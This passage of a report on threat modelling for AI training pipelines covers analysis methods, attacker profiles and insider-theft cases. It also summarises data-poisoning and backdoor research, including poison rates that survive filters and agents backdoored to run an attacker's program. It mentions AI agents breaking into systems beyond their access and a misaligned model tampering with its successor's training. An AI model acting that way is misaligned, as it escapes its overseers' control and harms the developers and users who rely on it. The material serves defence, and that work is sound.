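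Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues trace the omission partly to the diagrams, which had no symbols for elements such as outside machine-learning libraries. An analyst who goes through a map element by element won't find threats to elements it leaves out. The firm in this trial buys access to its model rather than training one, so the trial is only indirect evidence about training pipelines. But a developer that trains its own model depends on more suppliers, so the same omission would probably do it more harm.

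Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation that found STRIDE fairly slow and prone to missing threats. They also cite a study in which written descriptions of the system were sometimes more useful than the diagram for checking whether an analysis was complete. This supports the food makers' habit of describing every step in words.

### Starting from the attacker's goal

An attack tree works in the opposite direction. The team writes an attacker's goal at the top, then the ways of reaching it, then what each would require. Suppose the goal is a working copy of the weights and the team starts from checkpoint storage. An attacker might read the main store, get hold of a backup, or copy the weights from an evaluation machine.

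The tree also shows which routes are easiest. Where branches are alternatives, the attacker can take the easiest one. Where a branch has several requirements, the attacker must meet them all, so the effort adds up. If getting into the main store takes a stolen login and a second person's approval, but getting into the evaluation machine takes only the login, another safeguard on the main store gains the company almost nothing. STRIDE can miss this because analysts apply it to the store and the machine separately.

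A tree contains only the routes that its builders thought of, and it covers one goal. The imaginary developer would need other trees for a backdoor and for a ruined training run. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz build their trees after going through the STRIDE categories, which is sensible because the threats they list in that step can become branches.

### Borrowing from catalogues of known attacks

A team can also look up what attackers have done elsewhere. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. It also began grading each technique by the evidence behind it. For example, "feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

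For web collection, the imaginary developer could look up techniques for poisoning training data in ATLAS, read any related cases and note how strong the evidence is. This helps the team avoid both dismissing an attack that has already happened to somebody else and treating every laboratory result as an imminent danger. The team should repeat the search because ATLAS changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that a recent project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

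ATLAS does not show a company where it is exposed. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz note that it lacks an assessment procedure, so a team could go through every entry without asking who looks after the backups. Its recent additions also seem to focus on AI systems in use. Cunningham and Dotter single out threats to language models and to AI agents, which take actions with little supervision, and the project's first simulated attacks targeted company chatbots.

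The NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is better organised around training. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by what the attacker controls: some of the training data, the model itself, the documents the model reads while in use, or only the questions put to it. These categories separate people whom a simple map of the post-training run might group together, such as a labeller, who controls a little of the training data, and the researcher who launches the run, who controls the model. Vassilev and colleagues also point out that examples and ratings for post-training may come from large numbers of people, so poisoning can happen there as well as in the huge web collections used in pre-training.

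The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. An administrator who copies 2 terabytes of weights onto a drive does not rely on that, so the taxonomy is of little help with the most direct form of theft. By design, it also excludes how an organisation should act on the threats it finds, so it cannot be used to rank the steps.

### A questionnaire that scores the answers

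*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) does produce a ranking. It is designed for people who know their own system well but are not experts in attacks on machine learning. The system's owner chooses one possible attacker and fills in a three-part questionnaire. In the first part, the owner describes the system, including its task, data and type of model. In the second, they rate from 0 to 1 how easily this attacker could do certain things, such as manipulate the model's inputs. In the third, they use the same scale to rate how serious a loss of privacy, integrity or availability would be.

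The software combines these answers with success rates from published experiments and returns a ranked list of attacks. Shapira and colleagues tried it on six applications, including an email security system, and report close agreement with experts. If the imaginary developer applied it to outside labelling, they would name an employee of the labelling company as the attacker and have to put a figure on how much that person could do. Having to give a figure is useful because it discourages vague statements such as "contractors have limited access", which are hard to score.

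The result still doesn't fit the map very well. FRAME ranks attacks on a whole system, but a developer deciding which steps to protect first has to rank the steps. Its success rates come from the research literature, which may include no experiment comparable to an insider quietly editing the filtering code. The owner also has to repeat the questionnaire for every kind of attacker, and even a complete set of answers would cover only attackers acting alone.

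### Parties who look harmless one at a time

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of attackers who cooperate, lists eight parties in a pipeline. Data owners hold the original material, data providers collect and process it, code providers write the libraries, and model providers supply designs or ready-trained models. A trainer produces the model, an owner holds it, a service provider runs it, and clients use it. The imaginary developer is its own trainer, owner and service provider, but the list is useful for checking whether the map has left out an outsider.

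Duddu and colleagues define collusion as attackers coordinating so that the result of one attack improves another. Suppose a data supplier plants examples that make the model memorise certain records more strongly. The supplier learns no secrets by doing this. A customer who queries the finished model to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data may get only a faint signal, but if the two cooperate, the planted examples strengthen it. An assessor who considered each attacker separately would therefore underestimate the privacy risk.

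Duddu and colleagues found 28 papers on cooperation between someone who poisons the training data and someone who attacks the finished model, and 12 on cooperation between two attackers of the finished model. They also tested combinations that nobody had tried. In one experiment with small image models, an attacker tried to tell whether one sex made up 45% or 55% of the faces in the training data. Working alone, the attacker was right 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, though results varied widely between runs. Accuracy rose to 98% or 99% when the attacker used imitations of the model that a partner had built by querying it.

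Cooperation between attackers does not always help them. Duddu and colleagues predicted that poisoning a model would make it harder for a partner to imitate, and their results supported this. In one test, even the lowest rate of poisoning cut agreement between the imitation and the original from about 67% to 40%. But the poisoning also cut the original's accuracy from 62% to 34%, so we can learn little from this test about subtler poisoning that leaves the model working well.

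The review does not cover attacks in which two people both act during training, or theft of the weights file, and these cases matter most to a developer. For example, an engineer at the imaginary company maintains the filtering rules but supplies no text. An employee of a data supplier sends in text but doesn't know which of it the filter will reject. Each can remove the other's obstacle. The lower score that FDA allows for two-worker steps is justified only if the two are unlikely to be working for the same attacker.

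Twelve steps make 66 pairs, few enough to check individually. The team can ask whether someone at one step in a pair could supply what someone at the other lacks. Duddu and colleagues show how to shorten the list. An attacker who can already read the weights doesn't need a partner to imitate the model. The team can drop such a pair, but it should then treat the person with access to the weights as a threat even without a partner.

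### What the first map leaves out

The map is most likely to be missing the parts that nobody thinks of as part of the pipeline, most obviously copies of the weights. A post-training team that keeps 30 trial versions has 60 terabytes of working models to account for.

Developers often make compressed copies of a model, storing each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines. At half a byte per weight, the imaginary model shrinks from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes. A forgotten compressed copy could give a thief most of the model's value in a quarter of the data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) identifies conversion as an opening for tampering too. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which a model appeared harmless at full precision but was harmful once compressed. If the imaginary developer tests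 the full version and serves the compressed one, its release approval applies to a different file from the one it serves. The map should therefore show conversion as a separate step, and the evaluators should test the compressed model.

Evaluation machines are easy to overlook because they produce only scores, but they need the complete weights and may run test software from many outside authors. A team might set one up for two weeks of testing before a release and leave it running for a year. Because it serves no customers, it may not be on the list of important systems.

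Research sandboxes have looser rules so that staff can try things quickly, and staff often download other people's models into them. According to Smith and Ingram, investigators found more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and more were still turning up a year later. Opening one of these files could run an attacker's code on the machine. If a researcher has also copied a checkpoint into the sandbox to compare it with a public model, a stranger's code and the company's weights are on the same machine. Staff may not remember every such copy, so the team should also search storage for large files and check the bills for rented computers.

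Suppliers have suppliers of their own. In late 2022, an attacker published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. Computers that installed a test version of PyTorch could receive the malicious package, which sent out user names, system settings and private files. A map with a single box for PyTorch would have omitted the component that the attacker impersonated. Labelling companies may also pass work to subcontractors, and data brokers may resell data they bought from other brokers.

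Smith and Ingram divide the exposed parts of an AI system into models, data, software, the environment the software runs in, and hardware. The twelve steps have no row for hardware, so the team has to record who supplies and services the chips in both the pre-training row and the server row.

No developer can follow every chain to its end. Where the team doesn't know who supplies a supplier, or whether anyone kept a copy, it should write "unknown" on the map. A blank looks the same as "none", and the people who later score the step may give it a low score as a result.

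## Describing the attackers, and insiders above all

The map records who can access each step of the pipeline. To score a step, the team also has to decide who might misuse that access and how far they would go. A labeller with a grudge and a foreign intelligence service could both alter the same file of ratings, but the intelligence service is more likely to wait a year for the best moment.

### Writing a profile that assessors can score

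"Hackers" is too vague a description to score. One assessor will picture a teenager and another an intelligence service, and their scores will differ for that reason alone. A usable profile states the attacker's aim, starting access, skill, money, patience, and what they would lose if caught.

The attacker's aim determines whether the profile counts towards the theft score, the tampering score or both. Access, skill and money determine what the attacker can reach and whether the attack would work. Patience matters because someone who copies a few files a week may never trigger an alarm set for large transfers. The consequences of being caught rule out some methods. An employee who means to stay in the job will avoid anything a log ties to their name, while one about to leave the country may not care.

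An attacker profile for the imaginary developer's filtering code might describe a data engineer whom a rival has secretly offered a job. The engineer can edit the filter rules and read the rejected text, has no budget, will spend six months on the attack and risks prison. With this profile, an assessor can ask specific questions, such as whether anyone else reads a change to the rules before it takes effect.

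### Five grades of attacker

RAND offers a common scale for skill and money. Its five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) grade an operation by the people, time and budget it is comparable to. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting AI know-how, give the definitions:

| Grade | Comparable to | Time | Budget | Starting position |
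|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; for the insider, significant access |
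| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

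The OC grades describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. A developer therefore has to judge both how capable a state is and how badly it wants the developer's model.

Insiders don't fit the scale well, since a disgruntled researcher doesn't have anything close to ten colleagues and $1 million. RAND puts them in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate, although the measures only partly overlap. A team that treats OC3 as one kind of attacker could spend its whole budget on keeping out crime syndicates and do nothing about insiders.

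RAND also designed the scale for theft, and the report on model weights that introduced it (RAND, 2024) left out the poisoning of training data. The grade is of little use in assessing that kind of attack, because an amateur with $1,000 can publish web pages as easily as a state can. Even for theft, the lowest grade, OC1, deserves some attention. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought OC1 attackers could feasibly obtain a company's know-how by several routes, among them exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These routes depend mostly on the defender's mistakes.

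### Who would tamper and who would steal

Banerjee and Aarne profile four kinds of attacker who might tamper with a model: states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist groups. They consider states the most likely. States have strategic reasons to tamper, large budgets and a record of sabotaging nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. But they risk diplomatic trouble or retaliation if the victim traces the attack. They also have a limited stock of zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about, and may not want to use one on a minor target.

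Money restrains states less than it might seem. RAND notes that a state with existing tools and infrastructure pays far less for one more attack than it would to mount that attack from scratch. RAND also warns that a developer's weights are much harder to protect if its own government has a history of covert operations at home, so the list of states should include the developer's own as well as foreign ones.

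Terrorist groups might want a model to favour their cause, or a military system to fail in battle. Banerjee and Aarne think these groups are moderately likely to try, but less likely than states to succeed. Their small budgets and modest skills push them towards crude poisoning of public data, though better AI hacking tools could change that.

Criminal gangs rank low for tampering because they can make more money from ransomware, or from stealing the weights to sell or hold for ransom, than from secretly changing how a model behaves. Banerjee and Aarne consider one exception, in which a gang biases a model that financial firms use for trading advice and buys the favoured shares beforehand. The gang would have to predict how traders would respond to the model, time its purchases and avoid detection by market regulators. The imaginary developer should therefore keep criminals on its list but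 count them mainly in the theft scores.

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to tamper. The threat of prosecution deters them, but those who do act are more likely to succeed because they know the systems and the gaps in monitoring. Where no foreign government is involved, US prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether it covers someone who subverts a model through access their employer gave them.

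### Kinds of insider

In food defence, assessors assume that the attacker works at the plant. An AI developer can likewise start by assuming that the attacker works for the company, but a single "insider" profile would leave out large differences between insiders.

A recruited insider works for an outside sponsor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery and seduction among the ways to recruit one, along with placing a candidate, where the attacker's own agent applies for a job. A recruited insider can combine an employee's access with a state's money and advice, and is therefore more dangerous than either the employee or the state alone. The sponsor may also wait until the employee moves to a more useful team.

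An aggrieved insider wants to hurt the company or a rival within it. Sabotage is the natural choice because it may not require a buyer, an accomplice or a way to get data out. In 2024, for example, ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with its model training.

An employee who is being extorted doesn't want to do harm and may be looking for a way out. The employer partly determines whether they find one, because someone who expects to lose their job for reporting a threat will probably keep quiet.

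Careless employees are not attackers, because they intend no harm, but attackers use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts worried most about human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through people. They stressed leaks through casual conversation, conference talks and social events, which technical controls alone can't prevent. Carelessness matters most for know-how, because a researcher can explain a training technique in conversation but can't pass on a trillion weights that way. The team should record carelessness as a weakness of the pipeline step and ask which attacker would exploit it.

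Contractors and suppliers often have the same access as employees but not the same ties to the company. The supervisor at the imaginary developer's labelling supplier can change every rating, but the developer has never interviewed them and may not know their name. If the developer discovered tampering, it could end the contract but might have little else to threaten the supervisor with, especially in another country. Former employees also lack an employee's ties to the company, but they keep their knowledge and sometimes a working login.

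Executives are the hardest insiders for an ordinary security programme to cover because they run it. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might expose them. An executive might be tempted to put a secret loyalty into a very capable model to gain power over public debate or policy. Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents. Those cases show that leaders can deceive outsiders when nobody holds them to account, but none involved tampering with an AI model, so they are only indirect evidence of how likely such tampering is.

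### The engineer who copied Google's supercomputer designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology* (2026). The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine for training large models. He took know-how rather than model weights, and it would have helped a rival build a computer to train its own models.

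Ding's method required no special skill. Prosecutors say he copied material from the files into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them (ABC News, *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, 2024). A system that tracks particular files might well miss this, because the PDFs were new documents.

By June 2022, Ding was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own. Prosecutors said he didn't tell Google about either, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (2026). They also alleged that he had an intern use his badge at Google while he was promoting his company in China, so that he would appear to be at work.

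Google confronted him in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload, when it noticed him uploading more files. He told an internal investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. That month, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer. Google learned of his pitch to investors after he resigned. Its monitoring had missed about a year of uploads, and the badge records had apparently misled anyone who relied on them.

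In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts. He ruled that the evidence couldn't prove Ding had known or intended, during the months of copying, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (2026).

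Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, 2026). In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

The sentence is useful for the profile's last entry. Each theft count carried up to ten years, but the judge put the standard sentencing range at zero to six months. He went above that range because he thought it understated how serious the theft was. A team that assumes every thief expects decades in prison will overestimate how much the law deters theft.

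### The recorder in the OpenAI conference room

In a second case, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized audio recorder in a USB port behind a conference-room television on 30 September 2026. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026). Federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not yet come to trial. Prosecutors allege that he used an AI chatbot to help program the device to record when it detected speech and to encrypt its memory card.

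The room had no security camera when the recorder was placed there. Cameras elsewhere showed the engineer near the room nearly a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). An unattended bag found in another room contained his wallet and a similar recorder. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

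In October, prosecutors stressed his links with Saudi Arabia, where he is a citizen. They told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project, and that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh. His lawyers replied that he was seeking US citizenship and had an interview scheduled for November, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The judge ordered him held as a flight risk.

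By late November, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November, the judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" at present. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. The trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence wants a delay, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* (2026).

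Whatever the verdict, the recorder shows that a map drawn only from data flows is incomplete. Such a map would omit conference rooms because they hold no files, even though people discuss research, product plans and perhaps security arrangements there. A developer should add these rooms to its map as places where someone could steal know-how.

### Warning signs and their limits

The obvious precaution of watching people's access more closely once they resign would have come too late in Ding's case. He had done most of the copying from Google's network by the spring, and he downloaded the material to his own computer months later, shortly before resigning. The uploads, the undisclosed jobs and the false badge records were stronger signs. Each might have looked innocent on its own, since engineers often travel and start companies, but together they would have been hard to explain.

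Personal traits are much weaker evidence. Suppose that two of the imaginary developer's 600 employees would steal if they could, and that a screening test identifies 80% of such people while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. These figures are illustrative and probably overstate the test's accuracy. On average, the test would flag 1.6 would-be thieves and about 30 innocent employees, so roughly 19 of every 20 people flagged would have no intention of stealing. Resentment, debt and a wish to change jobs are far more common than theft. Monitoring for specific acts, such as bulk copying to a personal account, works better because fewer honest employees have a reason to do them.

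Known cases also include only insiders who were caught. More careful insiders may behave differently. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer can therefore use published cases to help decide what to look for, but not to estimate how many insiders it has missed.

### AI agents with a colleague's access

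AI agents now do work that developers used to give only to staff, such as editing code and running experiments, and they need access to do it. Banerjee and Aarne include them as attackers because a model might develop unintended goals during training, then tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. They thought models probably couldn't do this yet, but might be able to soon.

The Indian Express reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. The incident shows that a model can get into systems nobody gave it permission to enter. The access entry in an agent's profile should therefore include what the agent might obtain for itself as well as what the developer granted. The incident doesn't prove that the agents had a lasting hidden goal, and secretly altering a successor is a different task from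 breaking into a company.

The agent's aim is harder to specify. An agent could cause harm because of a goal it acquired in training, because it pursues an ordinary task too aggressively, or because an attacker planted instructions in something it reads. The usual assumption that an inside attacker intends harm fits only some of these cases. When scoring, the team can leave the motive open and assess what damage the agent could do at each step.

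Agents also differ from people in what deters them. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a misaligned agent that is caught faces retraining, modification or withdrawal. That might deter an agent that wants to preserve its goals, but it won't deter one that is merely overdoing a task. A developer may also run hundreds of copies of one model, all with the same flaw. If one copy writes a change to the training code and another approves it, the change has two sign-offs, but they are hardly independent.

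Agents can also make human attackers more capable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with broad access may reveal restricted information to staff who aren't allowed to see it. In the recorder case, prosecutors say the engineer used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some internal systems, including the company's main code repository. OpenAI later thanked them for sharing their findings. RAND's grades compare an operation to a number of skilled people, so a three-person team whose AI does the work of ten professionals may belong in OC3.

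### Eight profiles for the imaginary developer

With these attackers in mind, the developer could write the following illustrative list.

| Profile | Aim | Starting access | Skill and money | Patience | Cost of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | Steal weights or plant a backdoor | None, or a recruited employee | OC4 or OC5 | Years | Diplomatic trouble, retaliation |
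| Recruited data engineer | Steal know-how or weaken filters | Filtering code and training data | Expert, with a sponsor's help | Months | Career, perhaps prison |
| Aggrieved administrator | Ruin a training run | Training machines and checkpoints | Expert, no budget | Days | Career, perhaps prison |
| Labelling supervisor | Slant the ratings for pay | All of one contractor's ratings | Modest | Weeks | The contract |
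| Executive | Instil a secret loyalty | Can order exceptions to controls | The company's own staff and machines | Years | Position, prosecution |
| AI coding agent | Uncertain | Code, and whatever it can break into | High, in many copies | Varies | Retraining or withdrawal |
| Criminal gang | Steal weights to sell or ransom | None | OC3 | Months | Prison, if police can reach them |
| Terrorist group | Spread propaganda or cause failures | Public web | OC1 or OC2 | Weeks | Prosecution, military retaliation |

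For each step, assessors should use the attacker profile that produces the highest score. Averaging would understate the risk when one attacker can reach the checkpoints and the other seven can't. RAND similarly rated each grade by its member most capable of the attack in question.

### The price of strict vetting

Because insiders can do so much harm, a developer may want to investigate every candidate closely before hiring them. For the strongest protection of know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Vetting could expose a false identity or an undeclared employer, and might deter someone planning to join as a spy.

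OpenAI's recent history also suggests that trust alone is not enough. The Indian Express reports that, according to five people familiar with the company's practices, anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees had raised security concerns before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, restricts access to its most sensitive work and doesn't keep model weights in the shared repository.

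But openness also helps these companies recruit, and scientists who discuss their work freely may find ideas that isolated teams would miss. RAND's experts disagreed most about strict measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Only two of the 32 people RAND interviewed were specialists in insider threats, so the report doesn't settle the matter. Banerjee and Aarne point out that dividing up information also creates a security risk, because it concentrates power in the few people who still see everything, which helps an executive insider.

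Vetting at hiring does little about people who change later. Google hired Ding about three years before he began copying files, and the Chinese company that offered him a senior job was new. Repeated checks might have caught him, but they would have intruded for years on the lives of thousands of honest colleagues.

Nationality is an even worse basis for suspicion. Both engineers were foreign nationals, but the judge in Ding's case found too little evidence that he intended to help the Chinese government. Days after the arrest in the OpenAI case, the US attorney general publicly described an alleged theft "by a Saudi national" and a serious threat to national security, but prosecutors have since said they know of no evidence that the engineer worked for a foreign state. Foreign links attract investigators and reporters, so the published cases probably exaggerate how well nationality predicts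 theft. If a quarter of the imaginary developer's staff came from countries on a watch list, the company would have 150 suspects and no reason to look at the other 450 employees.

It would also lose some of their goodwill. An engineer who feels under suspicion because of where they were born has less reason to report an approach from a foreign official, and the developer badly needs such reports. Rules based on access avoid much of this unfairness. If everyone who handles confidential designs needs a second person's approval to move them to an outside account, the rule covers an engineer like Ding wherever he was born, and can also cover the chief executive.

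## Assessing data collection: how little poisoned text is enough

Anyone can try to poison web data, because the developer's software collects pages that strangers publish, while most other steps in the pipeline require a login, a contract or a stolen password. For the attack to work, the software has to collect the poisoned page, the filters have to accept it, the team has to include it in the training run, and its effect has to survive all later training. Tampering with bought data, filtering code or the data mix (steps 2, 3 and 6 on the map) requires inside access at the developer or a supplier, but an attacker with that access can remove several of these obstacles.

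### Getting text into the training set

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets by buying $60 worth of expired domain names. This was possible because the datasets were only lists of links to images. At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

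Six of the ten datasets they examined now come with digital fingerprints, which reveal whether an image has changed since the dataset was made. Fingerprints don't help with text that was malicious from the start, and some opponents of AI now run services designed to corrupt training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced the output of several of these services. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three such sites. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. The rest came from tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless pages of generated nonsense. One tarpit page from 2025 had also reached FineWeb, a public training set. Zhang and colleagues showed that deliberate junk reaches training data, but they didn't train a model on it to test whether it changes the model.

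An attacker doesn't even need a website. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for someone who posts comments on other people's pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then swapped their own text for real comments in stored copies, which left the live sites untouched, and ran the copies through public tools, including the filters behind Olmo 3's data. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for format, language and quality. The overall chance is the product of the three:

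0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At those odds, an attacker who posted on random pages would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 comments into the final set. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need about 6,300 posts, which is feasible with automated posting. The true number is probably higher, since some sites block automated posts in ways that a stored copy doesn't show. Graf and colleagues also examined advertisements, which failed completely because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load.

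Deduplication made no difference to the comments, although it can remove a lot of text. For the Beam model, removing exact copies cut 245 billion raw pages to 97 billion, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But deduplication stops only attackers who reuse text. Zhang and colleagues found that one tarpit reused its pages so often that deduplication reduced 179 captures to 55 documents. Poison Fountain generates a new text for every request, and all 14 of its captures were different.

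Quality filters mostly judge the form of a document. When Zhang and colleagues checked 164 code samples from Poison Fountain by hand, 66.5% had faults such as broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code. Its prose passed at rates from 0.1% to 50.8% across three pipelines. The strictest pipeline also rejected 99.8% of ordinary web pages, so it wasn't detecting errors. In another test, a tarpit's pass rate varied between 16.4% and 91.9% depending on one detail of its page format. An attacker can run the public filters privately and revise the text until it passes.

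### How many documents a backdoor takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, reports that poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data had effects that lasted through post-training. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 20 billion tokens, more than most attackers could place.

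Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough, rather than a fixed share of the data. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Larger models received more clean text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds.

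The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents weren't enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, over 20 times the share, but the attack worked no better on that model.

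In a second test, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned documents again mattered most, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the effect also depended on the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, across 161 runs of later fine-tuning.

These results have limits. Gibberish does far less harm than a hidden loyalty would, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survived realistic post-training. Their largest model was also much smaller than the imaginary developer's trillion-parameter model. They used at most about 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the largest Olmo 3 model was trained on about 170. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger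 models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex plan for leaking data.

### Harmful behaviour takes more text

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harmful behaviour would survive post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from about 500,000 poisoned documents. They then post-trained the models on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agents download and run an attacker's program.

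The attack survived, and with a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, it grew stronger with model size. The largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest agent did so on only 10.5% of prompts. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability.

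In single runs with the rare string, the success rate fell from 20.0% with the full 500,000 poisoned documents to 1.4% with 2,500. So although 250 documents were enough for one simple backdoor, a developer shouldn't assume that they are enough for every behaviour an attacker might want. A 1.4% success rate could still matter in an agent with millions of users.

Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. To poison the imaginary developer's run of 20 trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 500,000 documents if the number matters, but about 100 million if the share does. At Graf and colleagues' odds, that means 13 million comments in the first case and 2.5 billion in the second.

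A general bias may fade more easily than a backdoor. Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model preferred the chosen company 71.5% of the time after pre-training, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Clean post-training cut this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Larger models kept a smaller share of the bias, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for backdoors. One plausible reason for the difference is that post-training contains plenty of ordinary conversation, which can correct a general bias, but no examples of a backdoor's trigger.

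### When dilution stops protecting

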